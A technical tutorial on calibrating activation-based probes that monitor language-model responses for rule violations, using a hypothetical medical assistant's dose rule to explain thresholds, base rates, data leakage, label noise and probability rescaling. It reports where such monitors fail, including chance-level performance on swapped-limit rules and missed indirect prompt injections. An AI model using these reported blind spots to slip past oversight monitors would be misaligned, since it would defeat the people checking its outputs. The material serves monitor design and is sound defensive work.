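# Calibrating activation-based compliance classifiers and setting their decision thresholds

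## What a compliance probe measures and what its score means

A compliance probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal states and scores whether a response breaks, or is about to break, a stated rule. Organisations that use language models to serve customers or patients have many of these rules, such as not promising refunds or not giving individual medical advice. Breaking them can be expensive. Air Canada, for example, was legally responsible for refunds that its chatbot had mistakenly offered (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025, *DynaGuard*).

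A probe outputs a score, and the decision threshold is the score above which the system raises an alarm, withholds the response or calls in a human reviewer. Choosing a sensible threshold requires knowing what the score means and how rare violations are.

The operator of a hypothetical medical assistant forbids it to recommend a dose to an individual patient. The assistant may explain what ibuprofen does but may not tell a parent how much to give a feverish four-year-old. It gives 100,000 responses a day, and 500 of them (0.5%) break the rule.

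### Hidden states and the linear probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers that represents the text so far. These lists are called hidden states, or activations. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes the hidden states at the last position of a question, just before the model writes its first token, as a grid of 29 layers by 2,048 numbers.

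A linear probe takes one such list, usually from a single layer, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. With x for the hidden state, w for the weights and b for the bias, the raw score is

z = w · x + b

A sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts the raw score z to a number between 0 and 1. A raw score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 2 becomes 0.88 and a score of −3 becomes 0.05. Training finds the weights and bias that make these outputs fit a set of labelled examples. The output looks like a probability, but it tends to be overconfident on new cases.

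A response has many tokens, each with its own list of numbers, so the designer also has to decide how to combine them into one score. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) averages the hidden states of all the tokens in a prompt before applying the weights. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) compares a probe that reads only the last token with one that reads every layer, scores every token and keeps the highest smoothed score. The choice affects what a score means, because an average can dilute one sentence about milligrams in a long and otherwise harmless answer, while a maximum reflects the highest-scoring passage.

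Probes add little computation because the model has to compute its hidden states anyway to write text, and the probe adds only its own arithmetic. On a model with 7 billion parameters, Wu and Wei's last-token probe has 3,584 weights and their all-layer probe has 100,352. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes at Google DeepMind to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, they put the computation at less than a ten-thousandth of what a language model needs to do the same job.

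The saving holds only for an operator who runs the model and can access its hidden states. *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (Rachmil, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) reports that reading the hidden states of the model that wrote the response added 0.03 to 0.05 seconds. When a second model first had to read the finished text, the check took a little under a second, compared with 1.47 seconds for GPT-4o-mini acting as a judge.

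*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) points out that if the hidden states follow deterministically from text an observer can already see, a probe can't add any information beyond that text. The probe can still be useful, because the hidden states may hold the information in a form that a weighted sum can pick out, but a high score is not evidence of hidden intent.

### Keeping a rule and going along with a request

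"Compliance" has two meanings in this literature, and they can conflict. Hoover and colleagues define a policy as a set of one or more rules and call an assistant compliant if it follows all of them. In research on harmful requests, a model "complies" when it does what the user asks instead of refusing. Rachmil and colleagues built a detector for company policies, but they use the second sense when they discuss benchmarks that measure how readily models comply with unsafe instructions.

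The medical assistant breaks its rule by giving a parent the dose they ask for, but under other rules, refusing a request is the violation. One policy that Rachmil and colleagues reproduce tells an agent to grant any discount of up to 15% that a customer requests. A landscaping firm's agent quotes $10,005, the customer asks for $8,504, and the agent violates the policy by refusing. A probe trained to separate refusals from answers that grant the request would probably classify this refusal as safe.

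For an operator enforcing rules, the natural convention is to make violation the positive class, so that a higher score means a more suspicious response and a "positive" is an alarm. Not every published score follows this convention. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) audit a range of detectors using their own score, which is higher for more compliant text, and they report that an automatic check caught a sign error during development. Anyone who combines detectors from different papers should first check which direction each score runs.

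### Counting right and wrong alarms

Suppose the medical assistant's operator sets a threshold at which the probe flags 1% of compliant responses and 70% of violations. A day's traffic then divides as follows.

| | Violations | Compliant responses | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 350 | 995 | 1,345 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 98,505 | 98,655 |
| All | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

The false-alarm rate (or false-positive rate) is the share of compliant responses that the probe flags, here 995 of 99,500, or 1%. The detection rate (true-positive rate, or recall) is the share of violations that it flags, here 350 of 500, or 70%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 350 of 1,345, or about 26%. Roughly three in four alarms are false despite the 1% false-alarm rate because compliant responses outnumber violations 199 to 1. On a test set with equal numbers of each, the same probe at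 the same threshold would have a precision of nearly 99%.

Studies often report two summary figures, F1 and AUROC. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. It depends on the threshold and, through precision, on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are violations. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen violation scores above a randomly chosen compliant case. It does not depend on a threshold, and it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

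### Forecasting a violation or reading it

A probe can read a model's hidden states before the model starts its response or after it finishes. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) uses a linear probe on the states just before generation to estimate the probability that a prompt will elicit a harmful response. The probes of Kramár and colleagues also read only prompts, but they classify the request itself rather than predict the reply. Reading the states early allows the system to intervene before the model generates any text.

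A probe that reads only the prompt has to predict a response the model has not yet written. Models normally pick their words with some randomness, so the same question may get a dose one time and a referral to a pharmacist the next, but the probe's score is the same both times. Prediction also gets harder when the model does more work between prompt and answer. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict from the prompt whether GPT-OSS-20B would solve mathematics problems. As they raised the model's reasoning effort from low to high, its success rate rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A non-linear probe still reached 0.76 at high effort, so some of the signal the linear probe missed was still present in a non-linear form.

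For the dose rule, a probe on the prompt mostly measures whether someone is asking for a dose, while a probe on the response can measure whether the assistant gave one. Text classifiers show a similar difference. Sadhu and colleagues tested WildGuard, a language model fine-tuned to moderate content, on compliance cases. Its AUROC was 0.785 when they presented the cases as prompts to screen and 0.875 when they presented the same cases as responses to judge.

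### One classifier in full: whitening

Rachmil and colleagues read finished dialogues. They describe the model's activations on compliant responses and measure how far a new response's activations lie from them, without training a boundary between compliant and violating examples.

The method starts from a set of compliant examples. It takes the hidden state at the last token of each and computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. Whitening then uses the covariance to put all deviations on one scale. It finds the directions in which compliant states vary most, measures a new state's offset from the mean along each of them, and divides by the standard deviation in that direction. A cloud of compliant points that was long in some directions and flat in others becomes round, with unit spread everywhere. The method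 keeps only the top 15 directions. If u₁ to u₁₅ are these directions and λ₁ to λ₁₅ the variances along them, the whitened coordinates and the score are

yᵢ = uᵢ · (x − μ) / √λᵢ

s = √(y₁² + y₂² + … + y₁₅²)

The detector flags the response if s exceeds a threshold.

Keeping only 15 directions reduces computation and also avoids an estimation problem. Each policy category supplied at most 80 compliant examples, while a hidden state of a 7-billion-parameter model such as Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers. Eighty examples are too few to estimate how 3,584 numbers vary together, and the full covariance matrix computed from them has no inverse. In a side comparison on that model, whitening with the reduction reached an F1 of 82.2%, compared with 67.2% for the Mahalanobis distance, the corresponding measure over all directions.

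The test data came from DynaBench, a benchmark by Hoover and colleagues with 543 handcrafted, mostly multi-turn dialogues in twelve business categories. The median policy has ten rules, and about 49% of the dialogues contain a violation. For calibration, Rachmil and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 contrasting examples per category, mostly single exchanges. They estimated the mean and covariance from the compliant examples in the first 80% and used the remaining 20% to choose the layer and the threshold. They set the threshold where the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate was largest. Because DynaBench contains only transcripts, the hidden states came from a surrogate model reading each dialogue, not from the model that wrote it.

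The table gives the F1 scores that Rachmil and colleagues report. A line added for comparison shows a system that flags every dialogue, which would have 49% precision and a 100% detection rate.

| Detector | F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Linear probes on Qwen3-8B, one per category | 44.7 |
| Linear probe on Qwen3-8B, all categories together | 63.8 |
| Flagging every dialogue | 66 |
| Whitening on Mistral-7B | 66.8 |
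| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 70.1 |
| DynaGuard-8B, fine-tuned for the task | 73.1 |
| Whitening on Qwen3-8B | 78.4 |
| Whitening on Qwen2.5-7B | 86.0 |

The headline figure of 86.0% comes from the best of five models. The fair comparison with the linear probes is on Qwen3-8B, where the scores are 78.4% against 63.8%. That gap is still large, but both linear baselines do worse than flagging everything, which suggests a problem with their thresholds or training data and not just a weaker method. Rachmil and colleagues suspect that linear probes need more labelled violations than were available. On a different compliance corpus, Sadhu and colleagues found that a regularised linear probe matched or beat a simple difference of averages at every size they tried, from 2 to 200 labelled pairs. The linear-probe score of 44.7% is therefore a poor guide to how well linear probes work in general.

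A detector can also have a high F1 and still raise many false alarms. In the category for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, the whitening detector had an F1 of 89% and a false-alarm rate of 41%, which is possible only if violations make up roughly two thirds of that category. In the regulations category, it had an F1 of 93%, a detection rate of 97% and a false-alarm rate of 14%. On the medical assistant's traffic, the regulations rates would produce 485 hits and 13,930 false alarms a day, so only about one alarm in thirty would be correct. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but also lose some of the hits. Rachmil and colleagues leave the systematic study of low false-alarm rates to future work.

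### What the score responds to

A high compliance score does not necessarily mean that a response breaks the rule it was scored with. Sadhu and colleagues tested whether detectors use the rule at all. Their own probe, which scores each case together with the rule that governs it, had a mean AUROC of 0.952 across twenty regulatory domains. When they deleted the rule and refitted the probe, the mean was 0.955. Substituting a rule from another domain made no difference either.

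They then built a harder test in which neither the rule nor the scenario alone predicts the answer. For example, one rule lets a bank apply light checks to dormant retail accounts below $1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below $5,000, and its partner swaps the two limits. Applying light checks to a dormant account with $2,500 therefore complies with one rule and breaks the other. Rachmil and colleagues' detector, with its published settings and no recalibration, had an AUROC of 0.498 on this test, which is chance level. Recalibration might have helped somewhat, but the best probe that Sadhu and colleagues fitted directly to these cases reached only 0.670. The task is solvable, since a language model that reasoned step by step reached 0.849 on a sample of 160 cases.

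DynaBench has a related weakness, in that a good result on it is weak evidence that a detector applies rules. A classifier that only counts words and never sees the policy reached an AUROC of 0.982 when Sadhu and colleagues trained and tested it on different parts of the test set, but it was close to chance when trained on the benchmark's separate training set. This does not show that the whitening method relies on vocabulary, since its calibration examples came from elsewhere.

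These probes seem to detect a broad resemblance to violations, which can be superficial. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. Detecting this resemblance can be enough for an operator with one fixed rule, such as a ban on recommending doses, because the probe has only one pattern to learn. If the operator later allows the assistant to repeat the dose printed on a package, the probe's scores will still reflect the old rule, and it will need new labelled examples.

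### Good ranking and true probabilities

The whitening score is a distance from the average compliant response, and it is not passed through a sigmoid. Over the compliant examples used to fit the mean and covariance, the average squared score is almost exactly 15, one unit for each direction, so a typical compliant response scores about 3.9. A response that scores 8 is about twice as far from the compliant average as compliant responses usually are. The probability that it is a violation depends on how many violations and how many compliant responses occur at that distance, which the score doesn't measure because the fit used no violations. A compliant response that is unusual for an innocent reason, such as its language, may also score high.

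Probabilities are calibrated when they match frequencies, so that about 20% of the responses to which a probe gives 20% turn out to be violations. A probe can be good at calibration or ranking without being good at both. Since 0.5% of the medical assistant's responses are violations, a probe that gives every response a probability of 0.5% is perfectly calibrated on average, but its AUROC is 0.5 and it is useless for finding violations. Doubling all the log-odds (the raw scores before the sigmoid) of a well-calibrated probe moves a case at 20% to 6% and a case at 80% to 94%. The cases stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change, but the probabilities are now wrong.

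A monitor can rank responses better than another monitor but give less accurate probabilities. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) compares monitors that predict when language models are sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems. The monitor that combined hidden states with other features had the highest AUROC, 0.772, but also the highest expected calibration error, 0.171. This error measures the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The monitor that used hidden states alone had an AUROC of 0.760 and a calibration error of 0.104. An operator who only wants to review the hundred most suspicious responses each day might prefer the combined monitor, but an operator who wants to act whenever the chance of a violation exceeds 10% would have to recalibrate its probabilities first.

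A score that ranks cases well can also have a badly placed threshold. Qwen3Guard, another moderation model, had an AUROC of 0.908 on Sadhu and colleagues' compliance cases, but its F1 at the default threshold was 0.158 because it flagged almost nothing. Without any change to the model, choosing a new threshold from ten labelled pairs per domain raised the F1 to 0.766, and using all the calibration data raised it to 0.804. Moving the threshold cannot fix a score that ranks cases poorly. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) examines detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read. When the planted instructions arrived indirectly, several detectors had AUROCs of 0.42 to 0.62, and they missed almost every attack even with a threshold tuned on benign cases of this new kind.

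## Choosing the unit of decision and collecting calibration data

Before fitting probabilities or setting a threshold, the operator of the medical assistant has to choose the unit of decision, how to divide and label its cases, and where to get them. The unit of decision is what one alarm refers to, which can be a prompt, a response, a conversation or an agent's whole task.

### From token scores to one score per response

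A probe that scores every token needs a rule for combining those scores. If z₁ to z_T are the raw scores of a response's T tokens, the simplest rules take their mean, (z₁ + … + z_T) / T, or their maximum. A moving average lies between the two. It updates a running value at each token,

e_t = α z_t + (1 − α) e_{t−1}

and the response's score is the highest value that e_t reaches. A small α gives a long memory, and α = 1 gives the plain maximum. A similar rule averages the scores in every window of, say, 16 consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average.

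Suppose the assistant writes 200 tokens to a parent about fever in children, including a ten-token passage in the middle on how much ibuprofen to give. The probe scores those ten tokens at 4 and the rest at −3.

| Rule | Raw score | After the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | −2.65 | 0.07 |
| Highest 16-token window | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| Highest moving average, α = 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.83 |
| Maximum | 4.0 | 0.98 |

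The probe and the response are the same in every row, but a threshold of 0.5 would miss the violation under the mean and catch it under the other rules. The choice of rule also affects the scores of compliant responses. A longer response contains more tokens that might score high by accident, so its maximum tends to rise with length, while its mean does not. A threshold set for one rule therefore can't be assumed to work for another, and the operator has to calibrate the score that the deployed system will compute. This is easy to overlook when training and deployment use different rules. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe at Anthropic that averages over 16-token windows in training but uses a moving average in deployment, because the moving average needs only one stored number.

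The differences can be large on long inputs. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds on short prompts, then tested their cyberattack probes on very long ones. A linear probe with the mean rule missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts. With a moving average, it missed 1.7% but flagged 13.6% of long benign prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity. The design they selected for further tests, which takes the highest attention-weighted average over ten-token windows, missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long benign prompts.

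The best rule depends on what the probe has to find. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared six rules for recognising conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. The mean and two weighted averages did best, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. Reading only the last token did consistently badly. A dose recommendation can fit in one sentence, which favours windows or a moving average.

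A few sensitive words in harmless text can trigger rules based on the highest scores. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, trained probes on the average of the eight highest windows and penalised isolated spikes in benign text. At a 1% false-alarm rate, this raised the detection rate for dangerous biology and chemistry requests by about 36% over strong baselines. The advantage was much smaller on general high-stakes conversations, which average about 300 tokens rather than 3,000.

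### How false alarms add up

The same effect appears one level up, when a conversation contains several responses or an agent's task contains several steps. Suppose a compliant conversation gives the probe n chances to raise an alarm, each with probability p. The probability that one check raises no alarm is 1 − p. If the checks are independent, the probability that none of them raises an alarm is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one false alarm is

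1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Without independence, the probability of at least one alarm in n checks can only be bounded. It is at least p, the probability of an alarm on a single check, and at most the sum of the n probabilities, np, or 1 if np is larger. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* points out that both bounds are attainable. The probability is p if all n checks always raise their alarms together, and np if no two ever do (as long as np is at most 1).

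| Checks per conversation | 1% per check, independent | 5% per check, independent | 5% per check, any dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 5.0% | 5% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 22.6% | 5–25% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 40.1% | 5–50% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 64.2% | 5–100% |

Checks within one conversation usually resemble each other because the user and topic stay the same, so the conversation's true false-alarm rate is probably lower than the rate calculated by assuming independence. The operator cannot estimate how much lower from the false-alarm rate per response, however many responses they collect. One safe option is to divide the false-alarm rate allowed per conversation by the number of checks. Allowing 0.1% per check guarantees at most 1% over ten checks, but if the alarms overlap, the threshold is stricter than necessary and detection suffers.

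It is better to calibrate on the unit of decision itself. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) count a safe sequence as a false alarm if any of its steps crosses the threshold, and set one threshold using whole labelled sequences. A step can be a token, a stage of reasoning or a turn in a conversation. In practice, the operator gives each compliant conversation the score of its most suspicious step and sets the threshold using those scores, which already reflect the dependence between steps.

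The unit of decision should match what an alarm acts on. If an alarm withholds one response from the medical assistant's user, the unit is the response, and the remaining calculations about the assistant use that unit. If an alarm closes the conversation, the unit is the conversation. At ten responses per conversation, 100,000 responses a day make 10,000 conversations, and a 1% false-alarm rate per response could wrongly close about 100 to 1,000 of them, depending on how many false alarms fall in the same conversation. The base rate can also change, because the 500 violations could fall in as few as 50 conversations (0.5%) or as many as 500 (5%).

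A conversation can also contain both compliant responses and responses that break the rule, so the operator needs to decide how to count an alarm on a compliant response in such a conversation. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* counts alarms on safe and unsafe attempts separately, so a case with both kinds of attempt counts toward both rates. The number of attempts per unit can also affect detection. In the paper's test of an agent exposed to planted instructions, a monitor of the visible text caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases at a 5% budget when the unit was one attempt, but 2 of 38 when it was ten, with the threshold recalibrated each time.

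### Splitting by request

The operator needs separate cases for training the probe, choosing a layer or smoothing setting, calibrating, and running the final test. Sadhu and colleagues split each domain's cases into 40% for training the probe, 20% for choosing the layer, 20% for setting the threshold, and 20% for a test that they ran once.

Splitting the data randomly by row can put responses to the same request in both the training and test sets. If an operator samples five responses to one parent's question, some will probably land in each set, and the test will partly measure how well the probe memorized that question. Overlap between training and calibration data also causes problems, because a probe tends to give compliant cases it was trained on lower scores than new ones. A threshold based on those scores will be too low, and false alarms in deployment will exceed the budget.

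*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* found this kind of overlap in a published benchmark for predicting whether a model will refuse a request. Of the 969 requests in the official test set, 207 also appeared in the official training set, and 52 of those were in the part used to set the thresholds. Removing all 207 changed little in this case. The activation probe's AUROC rose from 0.934 to 0.942 on the remaining 762 requests, and its detection rate at the 5% budget fell from 71.9% to 70.7%.

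Other studies show that leakage can distort results badly in either direction. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used contrast pairs, which are two nearly identical texts with opposite labels. When a random split put the two texts of a pair on opposite sides, accuracy at one layer was 24%, far below chance, because each test text closely resembled a training text with the opposite label. Accuracy was 56% when both texts of each pair stayed on the same side. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), short or templated responses produced identical averaged hidden states, and a probe could score well by matching them across the split. The medical assistant would have the same problem if it often answered with a standard sentence about asking a pharmacist.

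Leakage can also occur without duplicates. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes a dataset with several questions about each scientist, where an ordinary split puts questions about the same scientist in both sets. Giving every case a group label and keeping each group in one set prevents this. For the dose rule, a group should include all responses to a question, its paraphrases, both halves of any contrast pair and all turns of a conversation.

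Many publications don't give enough detail to check for this. *The Neighbour's Label* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of dialogue and confirmed that four had split their data by row or by window of text. Another 22 did not clearly state how they split it.

### Label errors when violations are rare

When almost all cases are compliant, even a low rate of labelling errors can make many of the labelled violations false. Suppose annotators read a day of the medical assistant's responses, recognise all 500 violations and wrongly mark 0.5% of the 99,500 compliant responses as violations. That adds about 498 false violations, so about half of the labelled violations are false.

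If enough compliant responses are mislabelled as violations to double the apparent base rate from 0.5% to 1%, probabilities fitted to these labels will be too high. The measured detection rate will be too low. If the mislabelled responses score like other compliant ones, a probe that catches 70% of real violations will appear to catch about 36%.

Violations that annotators miss can distort a strict threshold. If annotators overlook 50 of the 500 violations, those 50 are labelled compliant, and many of them will have high scores. A false-alarm limit of 0.1% allows only about 100 alarms on compliant responses, and the mislabelled violations could account for up to half of these. The operator would then set the threshold higher than necessary, and the classifier would miss more violations.

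Disagreement is often much greater than 0.5%, and it tends to be concentrated in the rare class. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) compared two automated judges on 400 responses. They agreed on 90%, but the second judge confirmed only 36 of the 62 responses that the first had called unsafe. Human readers also disagree with published labels. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators re-read prompts from a safety dataset and agreed with the original label for 72.5%. They relabelled more safe prompts as harmful when the prompts were adversarial. *CourtGuard* (2026) changed a label only if three human auditors all agreed, and still reports flip rates of about 14% to 15% for two widely used datasets, BeaverTails and ToxicChat.

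Some labels disagree because they apply different standards of harm, not because the facts are in dispute. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. In a manual audit, only 3 of 40 completions that the HarmBench benchmark had labelled harmful met a stricter criterion of actionable harm. The other 37 may have been harmful under a looser definition, but an operator who wanted to prevent actionable harm would have calibrated to the wrong target with those labels. The paper therefore interprets its detection rates as the share of attack prompts caught, not the share of harmful outputs prevented.

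For the dose rule, the operator should write down how to label borderline cases before annotation starts, such as repeating the dose printed on a package or confirming a dose that the user's doctor has already prescribed. A second person should then read every response labelled as a violation, about 1,000 rather than all 100,000, and a random sample of the rest to estimate how many violations the first reader missed. Removing ambiguous cases makes the test easier than real use. McKenzie and colleagues discarded cases with middling or low-confidence ratings and balanced their test sets, so their results do not show how the probe would handle the borderline cases in ordinary traffic.

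### Synthetic, curated and real data

Synthetic contrast pairs are most useful for training, especially before launch, when an operator has few if any real violations. A language model can write a compliant and a violating answer to the same question that differ mainly in the dose. However, the probe may learn patterns in the generator's writing. When McKenzie and colleagues first prompted GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes examples, its output relied too heavily on particular words. They then generated situations first and queries second, and filtered out examples that a word-counting classifier could label too easily. Their probe still wrongly flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors".

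Synthetic data work best alongside real cases. Adding as few as 32 labelled samples from the intended setting clearly improved McKenzie and colleagues' probes, and the synthetic data still helped when 256 real samples were available. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) started with one to ten real spam emails. Doubling that number with emails written by a language model raised the best probes' detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate by about 10 percentage points on average. Adding enough synthetic emails to multiply the number by 10 or 20 made performance worse, apparently because the probes learned the generator's style. They also found that with so few positives, training on many real negatives usually worked better than training on equal numbers of positives and negatives.

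Curated prompts are good for testing known difficulties. Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity experts collect benign requests that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain a famous data breach. Their selected probe flagged 6.7% of these, compared with 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. For the medical assistant, equivalent cases would include requests for general explanations of how dosing works. Curated prompts can't replace real traffic for setting a threshold, however. Difficult cases would push the threshold too high, and tidy instructions can leave it too low. Tehabsim and colleagues found that thresholds set on tidy instructions often exceeded their false-alarm budgets on real users' prompts.

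Developers can measure how often a system raises false alarms in use only by running it on real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two systems so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's production traffic. Their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic over a month in a shadow deployment, in which it scored the traffic without acting on it.

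Real traffic contains few violations. A random sample of 2,000 of the medical assistant's responses would include about 1,990 compliant ones, enough to estimate a 1% false-alarm rate reasonably well, but only about ten violations. The operator can find more by labelling extra responses with high scores, provided it records each response's probability of entering the sample and weights the response by the inverse of that probability. Otherwise the calibration set will make violations look far more common than they are.

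### What to freeze before testing

Choices made after seeing test results, including the choice of random seed, make those results look better than they should. Tehabsim and colleagues reran one published detector with 50 seeds on each of four models, and the seeds supplied with the detector ranked first on three models and second on the fourth. Trying many seeds is legitimate if the test data aren't used to choose among them. Kramár and colleagues trained 100 versions of each probe and kept the one with the lowest error on separate validation data.

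A fixed criterion also protects against errors that favor the desired result. Sadhu and colleagues decided in advance that their probe had to clearly beat trivial baselines in at least 12 of 20 domains. The count would have been 13, but restoring a baseline that a software filter had dropped and correcting a rounding error reduced it to 11, so they reported that the probe had failed.

The operator of the medical assistant should fix and record the following before opening the test set:

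- the wording of the rule and the labelling guide, including its borderline cases
- the unit of decision, the number of checks or retries it can contain, and how to count a unit with both compliant and violating parts
- the model version, the layer, and the rule for combining token scores, with its window length or α
- the grouping of related cases, and a list of which groups belong to which set
- the probe's weights and random seed
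- the source, dates and sampling weights of the calibration data
- the method for setting the threshold, the resulting number, and whether a score exactly equal to it raises an alarm
- the minimum number of calibration cases, and what to do if there are too few
- the detector to compare against, and the false-alarm and detection rates that would count as failure
- a commitment to run the test once and to report failed or missing cases

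## Turning raw scores into probabilities and testing them

With labelled cases set aside for calibration, the operator can find out how often responses with a given score turn out to be violations. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for the requirement that probabilities match frequencies. If f(X) is the probability given to a case, and Y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, a calibrated classifier satisfies

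P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p

for every value p that it outputs.

### Why a probe's own probabilities mislead

A linear probe on one of Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states has 3,585 parameters, including the bias. If the operator trains it on 1,000 labelled responses, requiring a raw score of exactly +1 for every violation and −1 for every compliant response gives 1,000 equations in 3,585 unknowns. These equations normally have a solution, although they may not if, for example, two responses with different labels have identical hidden states. The probe can therefore separate its training data perfectly, even if the labels were assigned at random.

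Training usually minimises the log loss, which is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the probe gives to a case's correct label. Doubling the weights and the bias doubles every raw score. If the weights already separate the classes in the training data, this moves every q closer to 1 and lowers the log loss. Each further doubling lowers it again, so no finite set of weights is best, and the size of the scores depends on when training stops. A new response on the wrong side of the boundary can then get a probability of 0.999 for the wrong label.

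Regularisation adds a penalty for large weights, which gives the training problem a finite solution. A heavy penalty shrinks the weights until most outputs lie near the middle of the range, which makes the probe underconfident. Engineers usually choose the strength of the penalty to improve accuracy or ranking, but that choice can still leave the probabilities too extreme or too moderate.

Measurements on real models show errors in both directions. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained regularised probes on 800 texts to predict whether an answer to a medical question was correct. Across four models and four writing styles, the probes' average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.341, and they were wrong about 37% of the time at a cutoff of 0.5. A probe that output only 0 or 1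 would have an ECE equal to its error rate, so the small gap between these two figures suggests that most outputs were near 0 or 1.

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, found that a probe predicting whether a small Gemma model had answered a question correctly was underconfident. They weighted the training data so that correct and incorrect answers counted equally overall, although about 75% of the answers were correct. As a result, an answer with a 75% chance of being correct gets a probability of about 50%. They also graded the test answers more leniently than the training answers, which accounted for about half of one measure of the miscalibration. Separability was not the main problem, since they had about 75,000 training answers for the probe's 2,305 adjustable values.

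### Four ways to rescale a score

The usual remedy leaves the probe unchanged and uses separate data to fit a simple map from raw scores to probabilities. This map is often fitted with the same log loss as the probe. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, discuss why a second fit with the same loss can help. A large classifier can overfit its training data, while a map with one parameter is unlikely to overfit the calibration set.

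In the table, s is the raw score, σ is the sigmoid and p = σ(s) is the probe's original output.

| Method | New probability | Fitted values | What it can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | σ(s/T) | 1 | Scores that are too extreme or too moderate |
| Platt scaling | σ(as + b) | 2 | The same, plus scores that are too high or too low overall |
| Beta calibration | σ(a ln p − b ln(1 − p) + c) | 3 | The same, with separate corrections for low and high probabilities |
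| Isotonic regression | A rising step function | Depends on the data | Any distortion that keeps the cases in the right order |

Temperature scaling divides every raw score by one positive number, T. Setting T above 1 pulls the probabilities toward 0.5, and setting it below 1 pushes them toward 0 or 1. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues popularised the method in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), after finding that the calibration of neural networks could worsen even as classification error fell. They called it the simplest and fastest of the methods they compared, and often the most effective.

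The best T is easy to find because the log loss has a single minimum as a function of 1/T. The exception is when the probe makes no mistakes on the calibration set at a cutoff of 0.5, which can happen by chance if the set is small. Mattei and Loureiro show that lowering T always reduces the log loss in that case, so the fitted T approaches 0 and the outputs approach exactly 0 and 1. They suggest keeping T at or above 1 or adding a little regularisation.

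Some researchers instead choose T to minimise the ECE, as *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) does. This can produce uninformative probabilities. If half the calibration cases are violations, a very large T gives every case a probability of about 50%, and the ECE is almost zero.

John Platt introduced his method in 1999 for support vector machines, whose raw scores are not log-odds. It also suits the whitening detector of Rachmil and colleagues, whose distances are not log-odds either. Those distances are never negative, so temperature scaling could never give a response a probability below 50%, whereas Platt scaling can because b shifts all the scores.

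Platt also softened the labels to prevent extreme fits. For a calibration set with N₁ violations and N₀ compliant cases, he replaced the label 1 with (N₁ + 1)/(N₁ + 2) and the label 0 with 1/(N₀ + 2). With ten violations and 1,990 compliant responses, the targets are 0.917 and 0.0005. The slope a then stays finite even if one cutoff separates the calibration cases perfectly.

Beta calibration is useful when a probe's low probabilities are about right but its high ones are exaggerated, or the reverse. The parameter a has more effect when p is small, because ln(1 − p) is then almost zero, and b has more effect when p is close to 1, because ln p is then almost zero. If a and b are equal, the formula reduces to Platt scaling, because ln p − ln(1 − p) is the raw score.

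Isotonic regression, which Bianca Zadrozny and Charles Elkan applied to classifier scores in 2002, assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. It sorts the calibration cases by score and uses their labels as starting values. Wherever a higher value comes before a lower one, it replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until the values never fall. Six cases with the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 become 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The two highest-scoring cases get a probability of 100% based on only two examples, which is a serious weakness for an operator whose threshold lies among the highest scores.

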